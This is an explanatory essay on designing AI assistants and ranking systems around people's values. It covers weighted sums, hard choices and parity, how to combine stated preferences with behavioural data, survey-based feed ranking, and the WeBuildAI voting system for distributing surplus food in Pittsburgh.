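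Among the 47 people with access to every slider, the average correlation between slider settings and questionnaire answers was 0.39, so a general values questionnaire is only a rough guide to what someone wants in a feed. The order of their new feeds was almost unrelated to Twitter's, with a Kendall's tau of 0.06 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking does not reflect the values users want to see. But a random shuffle would also score about 0, so the figure shows only that the feeds differ.

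People can also recognize a feed without liking it. Each person took part in only one session, and nobody had to choose which feed to keep reading. A weighted sum also applies each weight to every post, so a user cannot ask for posts about caring only when they concern politics.

### Twenty people and one kidney

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. They wanted to find out what simple models miss. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee and explained their reasoning as they compared pairs of patients. Two of the pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues' study, in which many people changed their answers from one day to another.

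For half of the participants, equal increases in an attribute did not always matter equally. One considered whether a patient had children but not how many, because losing a parent is terrible whether one child suffers it or two. Another began to worry about time on the waiting list at around five years, having learned that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Several ignored differences they considered small, such as two extra years of waiting when the other patient stood to gain five more years of life.

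The importance of one attribute could also depend on another. Some participants cared about a patient's dependents only if they were young. One gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar.

When the choice was difficult, some people went by the one difference that mattered most to them. Others gave each patient points and compared the totals. Many said they were doing something close to assigning weights, but they could only say which weights were larger. Four of the 20 changed their minds as they talked. One said working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of how well a patient would live after the transplant. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some of them wanted more information about the patients.

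Keswani and colleagues conclude that a weighted sum does not capture the thresholds and interactions in people's choices. If-then rules can capture thresholds, but covering every situation might take an unmanageable number of rules, and each person would need a different set. A neural network might predict the choices more accurately, but it would be hard to show that its process matched the person's.

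This is a fair argument against adding up raw numbers, but a weaker one against weighted sums in general. A designer who knows that Dana doesn't care about sleep beyond eight hours can cap the rating for rest there. The interviews also cannot show how much accuracy a simple sum loses, and people may describe their reasoning as tidier than it was. A follow-up, *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), built models from rules of thumb like these and reports high accuracy on kidney choices.

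Most participants thought AI could help with these decisions, but 17 of the 20 wanted it used cautiously, with plenty of human oversight. If people review only some decisions, the system has to select which ones to send them.

### A tie on Thursday

Next Thursday, Sam will be out for most of the evening. If Dana stays at home, her time with Sam is worth only 0.2, so declining the shift scores

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.30.

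Accepting also scores 0.30. If the two options really are equally good, Dana should be happy for the assistant to pick either, and even a slight improvement to one should make Dana prefer it.

Suppose her manager adds $6. Accepting now scores 0.33, so the assistant accepts. But Dana herself is as torn as before between working and a quiet night in, though she would certainly rather work for $66 than for $60. If the original options had been equal, the extra $6 would make her prefer the shift. Philosophers call this the small improvement test.

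In *Human in the Loop!*, a 2024 book chapter, the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang describes such options as on a par. They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically, each is better in some respects and both are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. Chang calls choosing between them a hard choice, as when someone decides whether to become a physician or an architect, or whether to live in the country or the city. A big enough improvement to one option would still settle the choice, so Dana would go to work if the Thursday shift paid $300.

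### Chang's two charges

In a February 2025 talk, Chang said that AI developers have made two basic mistakes about human values. Cheng summarizes the talk in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*.

One mistake is to assume that a proxy can stand in for a value across many situations. For example, a hiring program might score applicants by how closely their CVs resemble those of current employees, and so mark down good candidates from different backgrounds. Chang wants small, specialized systems that work with evaluative facts directly.

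Dana's score also contains proxies. If the assistant measures time with Sam by the hours both are at home, an evening they spend on separate phones counts fully as time together. GPT-4o's ratings in the feed experiments come closer to what Chang wants, but a post that expresses humility may not be sincere.

Laitinen and Sahlgren support part of this charge, agreeing that differences in measurable features are a poor guide to differences in value. Lying, for instance, is normally bad but can be good play in a game of bluffing. They propose adding people's evaluations to the training data, which is less drastic than abandoning proxies. A proxy can work well enough for a narrow task if somebody keeps checking it. For example, hours at home may be all the information about a relationship that an assistant needs if it only answers shift requests.

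The other mistake is to assume that for every pair of options, either one is better or the two are equal. A weighted sum always does this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Language models tend to do it too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models tested ranked nearly every pair of investment portfolios, but when two options were almost identical, their order on the page affected the choice.

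Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, found that models seldom expressed indecision when choosing between kidney patients, even when they could answer with a coin flip. On 14 forced choices, people went against the majority 17% of the time, while the eight models compared did so 0.2% to 6% of the time. The human figure reflects disagreement between people as well as any hesitation within one person. Training the models on a small number of human decisions made them express more indecision, but the cases in which they expressed it still did not match those in which people did.

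Chang proposes that software should recognize hard choices and return them to the person. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes how her team would apply this to recruitment. When two candidates are on a par, the system flags the choice, and the hiring committee decides which values matter most and helps adjust the algorithm for future decisions. The team is also making a prototype app that takes people through a hard choice of their own. The project, planned for one year, uses simplified "toy" models. The description gives no trial results.

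In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interviewer asked Chang what harm software does if it goes wrong only in hard choices, where neither option is worse. She compared relying on such software to letting well-meaning parents make all your decisions. Each decision might be fine, but you would become the person they wanted.

A fixed score settles every similar tie in the same direction, so its effects go beyond a single Thursday shift. If Dana's manager always adds $6, the assistant will accept the shift every Thursday that Sam is out, and by the end of the year Dana will have become a regular Thursday worker without ever deciding to.

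### Can software find a hard choice?

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees that current systems miss hard choices but thinks Chang has not explained why. Wang attributes this to optimization. To maximize a single score, the software needs a complete ranking, which has no place for two options when neither is better and they are not equal.

Some systems avoid a single score and instead list every option that no other option beats on every measure. Engineers call this list the Pareto front. Both of Dana's Thursday options would be on it, since one offers more money and the other more rest. But the options in many easy choices would be on it too, as in Wang's example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Both options make the list because preventing the Holocaust does not give you cake. The list also can't distinguish hard choices from choices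 between equally good options.

A language model can describe a choice as hard, and often explain why. Wang argues that the model is only predicting what people would say, and that data on people's choices rarely distinguishes a hard choice from indifference or doubt. This problem is serious for a model trained on data from millions of strangers, but less so for Dana's assistant, which can ask her which option she prefers and then whether another $6 would settle the choice.

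Wang also sketches a solution, which is to give the software several sets of weights, each of them a reasonable way to balance the person's values. If all the sets favour the same option, the software acts. If they disagree, it treats the choice as hard. For Dana's Thursday, the designer might use three:

| Weights (Sam, income, rest) | Decline | Accept at $60 | Accept at $66 | Accept at $84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
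| 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

At $60, accepting scores higher in the first row and declining scores higher in the last. With a $6 bonus the rows still give different answers, which matches Dana's own indecision. With a $24 bonus all three give the same answer. Wang has not built or tested such a system, but the sketch shows that the problem comes from using a single set of weights, and that software can add up scores and still detect a hard choice.

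The sketch also helps answer an objection from Laitinen and Sahlgren. Two options can each be on a par with a third without being on a par with each other. A night at home is on a par with both the $60 shift and the $66 shift, yet the $66 shift is plainly better than the $60 one. Laitinen and Sahlgren infer from this that a system would have to learn about parity from huge data sets describing pairs of items. The three rows above produce the same pattern without any data on pairs, but the designer has to decide which weights are reasonable. Asking Dana for her weights on several days would give a range, though part of it would be noise.

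### Perhaps Dana is only unsure

A critic could accept all of this and still deny that parity exists. On this view, one set of weights is correct for Dana, but she doesn't know what it is. A quiet Thursday might be worth $45 to her, or it might be worth $75. She still wouldn't know which if she were offered a $6 bonus, so she would still hesitate. Her hesitation in the small improvement test therefore does not by itself establish parity.

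But uncertainty does not fully explain her reaction. If $45 and $75 are equally likely, the night at home is worth $60 on average, so Dana should lean towards working a $66 shift, even if she isn't confident about it. If she has no leaning at all, something other than ordinary uncertainty is involved.

Suppose Dana knew exactly when Sam would be back, how tired she would feel on Friday and what the $66 would buy. If that settled the matter, she had been missing information, like the participants who wanted to know more about the kidney patients. Wang thinks some choices would stay hard even with full information. The standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. He could know precisely what each would achieve and still find neither better. Philosophers who think the difficulty is always a lack of knowledge would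 say he doesn't know how much each should count. Wang says they are in a minority but does not try to refute them.

The designer can decide to ask Dana without settling this first. Engineers who think only in terms of uncertainty also return choices to people. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011) describes software that offers a set of representative plans when it does not know the user's exact trade-offs.

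The two views differ over what to do with her answer. If Dana was unsure of a fixed weight, accepting the shift is evidence that she cares slightly more about money than the assistant had assumed, and the assistant should adjust her weights. If the options were on a par, her answer reveals no such weight. Wang gives the example of someone who visits Lisbon rather than Barcelona. They may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking it over, and a record of the trip would be the same in each case. The assistant can therefore treat Dana's answer as a decision about this Thursday, ask whether she wants it to apply to other Thursdays, and change her weights only if she keeps answering the same way.

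### Commitments, coin flips and interruptions

Chang thinks people can settle a hard choice by committing to one of the options, which creates a new reason to choose it. Somebody who commits to being a philosopher then has more reason to be one than to be a lawyer. People can also drift into an option without committing to it, as many do in relationships. A machine may predict which option someone would commit to, but Chang denies that it can make the commitment for them.

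Dana might decide to reserve Thursdays without Sam for sleep. The assistant could store this decision and decline shifts on those Thursdays from then on. Unlike the Tuesday agreement, this commitment involves only Dana.

Laitinen and Sahlgren agree that robots cannot make commitments of this kind, but they doubt that human commitments will solve the robots' problem. If a designer programs a robot always to prefer one option, the robot no longer treats that choice as hard, and the designer may have had no authority to make it for the user. New hard cases also arise when users choose their own settings. Dana's rule about Thursdays works until somebody offers her $90, and then she may be torn between the two.

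They suggest a simpler possibility, treating both options as good enough and flipping a coin. Chang objects that in a hard choice, the way the options compare never makes flipping a coin permissible, although it does when the chooser is merely uncertain. She treats outside reasons, such as saving time, separately, which leaves some room for a coin when the stakes are small. Wang thinks a coin is entirely appropriate for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for Sartre's student. Wang also warns that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice back to its driver would defeat its own purpose.

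For one $60 shift, Dana would probably rather the assistant flip a coin than send her another notification. A question is worth her time when the stakes are high, or when the same tie keeps recurring and her answers will add up to a habit. On evenings like this Thursday, the three sets of weights lead to different decisions only for shifts that pay between about $50 and $74, so the assistant can decide the rest without asking. If the designer let the weight on income vary from 0.2 to 0.4, with the weight on time with Sam making up the difference, that range would widen to between $42 and $96. The assistant will therefore interrupt Dana more often if the designer allows for more doubt about her weights.

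## Combining statements with behavioural data

Dana's swing weights imply that she should turn down most evening shifts, yet she accepted 8 of the last 10. Her assistant could use both facts, but its designer has to decide how much each should count. One option is to start from her stated weights and update them as she makes choices. With data on many people, designers can fit a single model to both surveys and choices, or train a model to predict survey answers from behaviour. The simplest option is to rely on behaviour, within limits that people set.

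### Revising a statement as choices come in

Suppose Dana's statements suggest that she would endorse accepting about 20% of requests. A statistician can write this as Beta(2,8), a probability distribution that gives her statements the same weight as ten past requests, two accepted and eight refused. The average of Beta(a,b) is a/(a + b), which here is 2/10. To revise the estimate, the assistant adds her acceptances to a and her refusals to b.

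Counting her 8 acceptances and 2 refusals in full gives Beta(10,10), or 50%. If the designer thinks her choices are a weaker guide and counts each at a quarter, the assistant adds 2 and 0.5. That gives Beta(4,8.5), or 32%. In general, if each choice counts for w:

estimate = (2 + 8w) / (10 + 10w)

| How much each choice counts (w) | Distribution | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(2,8) | 20% |
| 1/4 | Beta(4,8.5) | 32% |
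| 1/2 | Beta(6,9) | 40% |
| 1 | Beta(10,10) | 50% |

The assistant still scores each shift separately. It uses the estimate to check whether those scores lead it to accept roughly the right number of shifts in ten.

The designer could instead have started from Beta(8,32), which also averages 20% but gives the statement the weight of 40 requests. Counting Dana's choices in full would then give 16/50, or 32% again. Either way, the designer decides how many real choices her statement is worth.

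A fixed discount only delays the point at which Dana's behaviour outweighs her stated preference. If she keeps accepting 8 requests in 10, the estimate after 100 requests is 75% when each choice counts fully and 63% when each counts for a quarter, and both estimates keep rising towards 80%. The designer can prevent this by asking her again from time to time or by using only her most recent choices.

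No amount of behaviour can show what the discount should be. Suppose Dana accepts every request she endorses, which is a share q of them, and also accepts a share s of the others. Her acceptance rate is then q + (1 − q)s, and very different values give the same 80%:

| Requests she endorses (q) | Share of the others she accepts anyway (s) | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% |
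| 20% | 75% | 80% |

Dana's choices deserve full weight in the first row but are badly misleading in the last. Data from a thousand more shifts would make the 80% estimate more precise but wouldn't rule out any row. The designer could ask Dana after each shift whether she was glad she took it, but would then have to decide how far to trust her answers. Anwar and colleagues face the same problem and assume that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do.

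If the designer only wants to predict what Dana will accept, they can try several values for the discount and keep the one that best predicts her next choices. This would give a good forecast, but it would not show which shifts she endorses.

### One model for surveys and choices

In 1990 Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed a way to estimate people's weights from real choices and survey answers together. They assumed that people make the same trade-offs in both, but with different amounts of random noise. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, describe the model in full. The part of an option's value that the analyst can explain is

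V = β·x + α·w for real choices

V = β·x + γ·z for survey answers

Here x holds the attributes that both sources cover, such as cost and travel time, and β holds their weights, which the two sources share. The other terms belong to one source only. For instance, z can include a service that does not exist yet, or a bias that appears only in surveys. The analyst then looks for the values that maximize the joint log-likelihood:

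log L(α, β, γ, μ) = Σₙ ln [exp V(n, cₙ) / Σⱼ exp V(n, j)] + Σₘ ln [exp μV(m, cₘ) / Σⱼ exp μV(m, j)]

The first sum runs over real choices and the second over survey answers. The option the person picked is c, and j runs over all the available options. The noise scale, μ, is below 1 if survey answers are noisier than real choices and above 1 if they are less noisy.

Dana's weights from the earlier pairwise comparison gave her a 40% chance of choosing the week with more pay and less time with Sam. If μ were 0.5, the figure in a survey would be 45%, because noise moves every choice probability towards 50%. An evening would be worth $100 in both cases.

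An analyst cannot separate μ from the weights using survey answers alone, because doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged. Data on real choices determine the scale. The survey helps measure trade-offs that are obscured in real choices. For example, fast travel usually costs more, so it can be hard to tell from people's trips whether they care about time or money, but a survey can vary the two independently.

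Morikawa and his co-authors used the method for a Japanese rail operator that ran 26 trains a day on one route. Four had high-grade carriages at the ordinary fare, and passengers always filled them. The operator wanted to know how many people would switch from buses and cars if it upgraded more trains, but could not learn this from past trips. The researchers surveyed 445 travellers, who ranked rail, bus and car under hypothetical changes.

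Morikawa and colleagues estimated the value of an hour of business travel at about 1,500 yen from real choices alone, 400 from survey answers alone, and 560 from the joint model. These estimates are imprecise because the weight on travel time was not statistically significant in any of the three models. The noise scale was 1.33, not significantly different from 1. The joint model predicted that running 13 high-grade trains a day would raise rail's share of trips from 73.5% to 77.4%. It reproduced current ridership almost exactly, but only because the researchers had fitted it to do so. They did not report what happened after any upgrade.

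*Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026) applies the method to a survey that included e-scooters and shared electric bikes, which were not among the options in the real-trip data. But a noise scale corrects only for noise, so if people systematically overstate how much they care about time, the shared weights will absorb some of the exaggeration. Analysts also often treat repeated survey answers from the same person as independent, which is not strictly valid, according to *Combining RP and SP data*. Thirty answers from Dana provide less information than one answer each from thirty people.

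Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences*, make the weaker assumption that statements can be biased, as long as the same hidden traits drive both what people say and what they do. Suppose one job-seeker reports a 90% chance of taking a job whatever the terms, and another reports 90% if the wage is high and 10% if it is low. Both may exaggerate, but their answers still show that the second cares more about pay. The researchers use answers like these to group similar people, then use what people in each group did to estimate the effect of a change.

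They tried this on American survey data about health and retirement. People's answers in 2016 implied that poor health would raise their chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates based on what had happened by 2018 were smaller, and the combined estimates were close to these smaller ones. In this case the statements were useful for sorting people but overstated the effect. The method needs data from many people, so it would not help with Dana's ten requests.

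### Value as a hidden quantity

Survey answers can also serve as measurements of something that can't be observed directly. *Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data* (Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden, 2002) treated travellers' ratings of a service this way. Before the Twitter audit, *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) took a similar approach to Twitter's notifications. In its model, a user either values a notification or doesn't, and clicks, replies and retweets are imperfect signs of whether they do.

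To give "value" a meaning, the researchers needed one action whose meaning they were willing to assume, which they called an anchor. They chose the "See less often" button, and assumed that nobody who presses it values the notification. They also assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen. The model then learned from three days of data how strongly each other action indicates value:

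| Action | Probability that the user values the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicking on it | 65% |
| Watching its video | 77% |
| Following its link | 84% |
| Replying | 93% |

The model also learned that spending a long time in the app is a strong sign of value if the notification brought the user there (91%), but not if they were already in the app when they clicked (64%). A fixed weight for each action could not capture this difference.

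An earlier version of the model estimated only a 32% chance that users valued a notification they clicked on, below the 50% the researchers had assumed before seeing any behaviour. People often click on a notification to find out what it is before asking to see less of that kind, and the model had treated those clicks as signs of dislike. When the researchers changed the model to account for clicks leading to "See less often", the estimate doubled. They recognized the earlier version as wrong because they already expected clicks to be a good sign, so their judgement about what behaviour means shaped the result.

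Milli and colleagues accept that a measure like this needs further checks, such as whether it predicts survey answers. Interviews would help too, because people sometimes "favourite" a tweet just to bookmark it or end a conversation. In their own evaluation, they checked only whether the relationships in the model looked sensible, not whether users were better off with notifications chosen this way.

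### Predicting the answers nobody gave

Platforms that want to rank by survey answers receive very few answers. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and users respond less than 2% of the time (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is fewer than one answer per 10,000 views, so a platform that ranks by survey answers has to predict most of them.

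*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys. Surveys have one advantage over clicks, which is that a platform can show a survey to a random sample of users, whereas a small group of heavy users produces most clicks. But one platform reported that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers, so they accounted for roughly 4% of the variation.

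The wording of the question also affects the answers. Almost any video can pass as "worth your time", so most answers cluster at the top of the scale. YouTube once tried to spread them out by offering five options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can pick its question to get the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation.

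When a model learns from both sources at once, the clicks swamp the survey answers, much as Dana's shifts would eventually swamp her statement. Li and colleagues deal with this by giving the answers a small set of parameters of their own, which clicks cannot overwrite. They then train the main model to agree with the ranking those parameters produce:

total loss = behaviour loss + λ₁ × survey loss + λ₂ × disagreement between the two

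The loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The designers set λ₁ and λ₂, which serve the same purpose as the discount on Dana's choices. The best value of λ₁ differed between the two parts of the app they tested, and setting λ₂ too high made the ranking worse.

At Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) make a separate adjustment after the main ranking. In *Retentive Relevance*, they asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and corrected for the kinds of people who seldom respond. Their model then predicted the chance of a favourable answer for every user and video. Videos above 76% got a fixed boost, and those below 38% lost points in proportion to the shortfall. The rest kept their original score, which is a sensible way to treat uncertain cases when predictions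 are this rough.

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers keeps users coming back, though several platforms said privately that their predictions of those answers correlated with user retention. Companies have since published results from live tests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the third of these tests, which included more than 10 million people.

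| Survey question | Use of the platform | Users' feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with this video? (Kuaishou, 7 days) | Retention +0.04%, watch time about +0.5% | "Satisfied" answers up 0.5% to 0.9% |
| Likely to return for more? (Meta, 14 days) | Sessions per user +0.03 percentage points | "Not interested" clicks down 2.6 percentage points |
| Does this match your interests? (Facebook Reels) | Engagement +5.2% | High ratings up 5.4%, low ratings down 6.84% |

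These results suggest that a platform can act on what users say they value without losing its audience. But people may spend less time on a platform that stops ranking by engagement altogether. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users largely chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

It is less clear that users are better off. Companies want retention, but someone can truthfully say she is very likely to return to a feed she wishes she could quit. The question about returning helped predict who would come back the next day, raising accuracy from 78% to 83%, while questions about interests and time well spent added nothing significant. But the question about returning also comes closest to asking directly about the outcome Meta hoped to raise. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) reports further gains from correcting bias in satisfaction data, but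 its live tests measured "satisfaction" by retention, viewing and actions such as likes, without a survey.

Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes have no detectable effect on people's overall satisfaction with a platform, and that effects on general well-being are usually below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Small effects can still matter across a billion users, and a change with little average effect may strongly affect a vulnerable minority.

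Predicted answers also lose some of what made the real ones useful. Both of Meta's models take the platform's predictions of clicks and likes as inputs. If two people behave alike and differ only in what they would say, a model working from behaviour will predict the same answer for both. It would do the same for the three versions of Dana who accept 80% of shifts. These errors are also hard to check for because, as *USM* (2024) notes, hardly anyone answers surveys about several items.

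### Behaviour within stated limits

A platform can also rank by predicted behaviour and then remove or demote whatever a user has asked not to see. Buttons such as "see less", "mute" and "block" work this way, as does the limit on Dana's Tuesdays. A user only has to state such a limit once, and no number of clicks will weaken it.

Combining statements with behavioural data is difficult because few people state their preferences. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of users touch controls other than "follow". According to a Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on. When like counts were hidden by default, 35% of people left them that way. An unused control is therefore poor evidence that someone is happy without it. One platform increased participation tenfold. Platforms have tried techniques such as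 prompting people during a session and putting the control on every post.

Rare signals can still be valuable. When Facebook used clicks on the small "X" in the corner of posts to predict what people would dislike, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. But some people report or block posts to hurt a rival, so a platform that lets one person's limits affect other people's feeds has to cap that effect. Others click on things only to steer their own feeds, so ordinary behaviour is also partly a statement of what people want.

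### When the two sources conflict

Whichever method a designer uses, some statements and choices will contradict each other. Before deciding which should win, the designer can work through these steps:

1. Check for error. The shift app may have accepted some requests automatically, or Dana may have misunderstood a question. Chance is another possibility, but an unlikely one here. If she really accepted 20% of requests, she would accept 8 or more out of 10 only about once in 13,000 tries.
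2. Check for a change of circumstances. Dana may have taken the eight shifts while Sam was away, or before she set her goal for the deposit. If so, her choices and her statement can both be right, each for its own period.
3. Ask her, with both facts in view: "You said about 2 in 10, and you've taken 8 of the last 10. What would you like me to do?" Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, distinguish uncertainty that more data or a question can remove from uncertainty that will remain anyway. A single question is cheap compared with months of unwanted shifts.
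4. If the conflict remains, or Dana doesn't answer, choose which source governs this kind of decision, and tell her.

The order matters because the last step is a value judgement, and it would be a waste to make one about a software bug.

The best argument for giving statements priority over behavioural data is that people can correct them. Dana can read "2 in 10" and change it in a second, but she would have to behave differently for weeks to correct an estimate based on her behaviour. Statements are also the better default when she has said she wants to break a habit, when other people are relying on her, or when the company profits from the behaviour. The risk is that she spoke hastily, or described the person she would like to be, and the assistant turns down money she needs.

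Behaviour has real consequences, and Dana's acceptances may also reflect things she never thought to mention, such as an overdue bill. Relying on behaviour is a reasonable default for small, frequent, easily reversed choices, such as which song to play next, and for tastes that people struggle to describe. The risk is that the assistant will lock in a pattern Dana was hoping to change.

If there is no clear reason to favour the user's statements over their behaviour, or the reverse, the designer can consider which mistake would be easier to undo. An assistant that wrongly declines a shift might lose it for good, while one that wrongly accepts might be able to cancel the next morning. In a job that penalizes cancellations, wrongly accepting would be the worse mistake.

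A designer may occasionally doubt both a user's statements and their behaviour. Stray and colleagues ask, without answering, whether a platform that can infer that a user has an eating disorder should refuse to show her dieting videos, even though she wants to see them. To refuse, the platform's operators would need good evidence that such videos harm people like her, and confidence that they had inferred her condition correctly. They would also have to justify making an inference about her health that she never asked for. There is no comparable reason for Dana's assistant to overrule her about evening shifts.

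Suppose Dana replies that she would like to take about 4 shifts in 10 until she has the deposit. The assistant can start again from Beta(4,6). It should not add her old 8 acceptances and 2 refusals, even at a quarter of their weight, because she had them in front of her when she answered. Adding them would count the same shifts twice and raise the estimate from 40% to 48%.

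## Making one policy from many people's values

Dana's assistant has to suit only Dana and, on Tuesdays, Sam. If her employer used software to assign evening shifts to forty workers, one rule would apply to all of them, though some want the extra pay and others want to be at home. Liscio and colleagues call combining people's different values into one policy "aggregation". A food charity in Pittsburgh let the people affected by its decisions build such a rule.

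### Sharing out surplus food

412 Food Rescue passes surplus food from shops and canteens to non-profits such as food pantries and shelters. When a donor phones, a dispatcher picks the recipient and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place. Dispatchers often chose whichever organization was convenient or came to mind, and 20% of the recipients received 70% of the donations.

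The charity wanted software to distribute the food more fairly, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so always choosing the nearest recipient would favour those areas, while choosing the neediest could mean longer drives for volunteers.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year helping the people involved settle the question. They started with 23 participants from the charity's staff, recipient organizations, volunteers and donors. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions, and eight dropped out because their jobs or schedules changed.

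The researchers used earlier interviews to choose eight factors for the decision: travel time, the recipient's size, the poverty, income and access to fresh food in the area it serves, how recently and how often it had received donations, and the type of food. They left out addresses and the type of organization, because participants might have used these to guess the race, gender or age of the people being fed.

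### Two models of each person

Participants began by choosing between pairs of imaginary recipients, 40 to 50 pairs in the first session. The researchers used these choices to estimate each person's weights with a model closely related to the Bradley-Terry model. Participants then wrote their own rule by giving points to each factor. Afterwards, 13 of them answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update the learned model.

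Finally, the 15 participants answered 50 new comparisons and looked at unlabelled graphs of their learned model and the rule they had written, along with the cases where the two disagreed. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. Among the 14 people with results for both, the learned models matched an average of 83% of the new answers, and the written rules matched 78%.

For many participants, the learned model was the one they had completed most recently, so it reflected their latest thinking. The ten-to-five split is therefore weak evidence that learning from comparisons is the better method. Four of the five who preferred their own rule said it was better at weighing the factors that mattered and ignoring the rest. The fifth kept his rule even though it matched only 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%. He thought policy should come from principles, and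 he didn't trust his case-by-case choices.

One staff member favoured poor areas when she wrote her rule, but when she compared pairs, she thought about an ordinary working day and favoured short drives. Of the two resulting models, she chose the one learned from her comparisons as more practical, though she liked how the written rule pushed her beyond her usual thinking. A designer using only one of these methods would have missed the conflict.

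### How the models vote

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the available recipients, and the software combines the rankings with the Borda count. If there are m options, a voter gives m − 1 points to their first choice, m − 2 to their second, and so on down to 0 for the last. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with two voters and three options:

| Voter's ranking | a | b | c |
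|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Option b wins because neither voter ranks it last, while one voter ranks a first and the other ranks it last. *Robustness of voting mechanisms to external information in expectation* (2024) compares Borda with plurality voting, in which people name only their favourite, and finds that polarizing options lose more easily under Borda.

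In Pittsburgh, all but one of the participants thought a group's influence should depend on its role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Even the donors mostly ranked themselves last, because their involvement ends when the food leaves the building. Only three staff took part, so each staff member's model had about 15 votes out of 100, compared with 3 for each recipient organization's model.

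The software shows a dispatcher the top twelve recipients, with each one's score and its average rank in each group. The dispatcher makes the final choice.

### A pantry that closes early

If c drops out of the two-voter example, a and b tie with one point each. Option c came last, yet b needed it in order to win. With more voters, an extra option can change the winner completely. Suppose three people prefer a to b and two prefer b to a, so that a wins by 3 points to 2. Then c joins the list:

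| Ranking | Voters | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Now b wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about a and b, and everyone ranks c below b. If a, b and c are food pantries, whether a or b gets the bread could depend on whether c is open.

A defender of Borda could reply that c adds information. Two voters put it between b and a, which may mean that they think a is much worse than b. But c could also be almost identical to b, and a ranking would look the same. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a formula that shows how far the result depends on the list:

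average score of x = Σ μ(y) × P(x beats y)

Here μ(y) is how often y is the rival option, and x counts as beating itself half the time. Adding near-copies of c to the list would help b. The charity can guard against this by deciding in advance which organizations are eligible, such as all those that are open and can store the food.

Rankings also leave out how much people care. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) puts a limit on the damage this can do in a large election where people sometimes vote for the option that is worse for them. The best option's average benefit is at most

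β(1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

times that of Borda's winner, where β measures how reliably people vote for what benefits them more. The limit is about 2.6 when β is 2, and 10 when β is 10. It gets worse as people become more reliable because wavering is informative. Voters who split almost evenly between two options probably don't care much which one wins, but if they never waver, a slight preference looks the same as a strong one.

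### What changed in Pittsburgh

Lee and colleagues tested the finished software on the charity's records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018. The Gini index in the table measures how unequally the donations were distributed. It is 0 if every organization gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organization gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
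| Donations going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Picking recipients at random would have lowered the Gini index further, to 32, but without favouring poorer areas. In this test, the policy was fairer than the dispatchers' usual choices and made drives slightly shorter, although the charity had worried that fairness would lengthen them.

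The test was a simulation. The software skipped organizations that were closed or could not take the food, but the simulation did not include unanswered phone calls. The researchers compared the software only with busy dispatchers and random choice. A simple rule written by one staff member might have done just as well, so the figures support using software but provide little evidence about whether people should vote on what it does.

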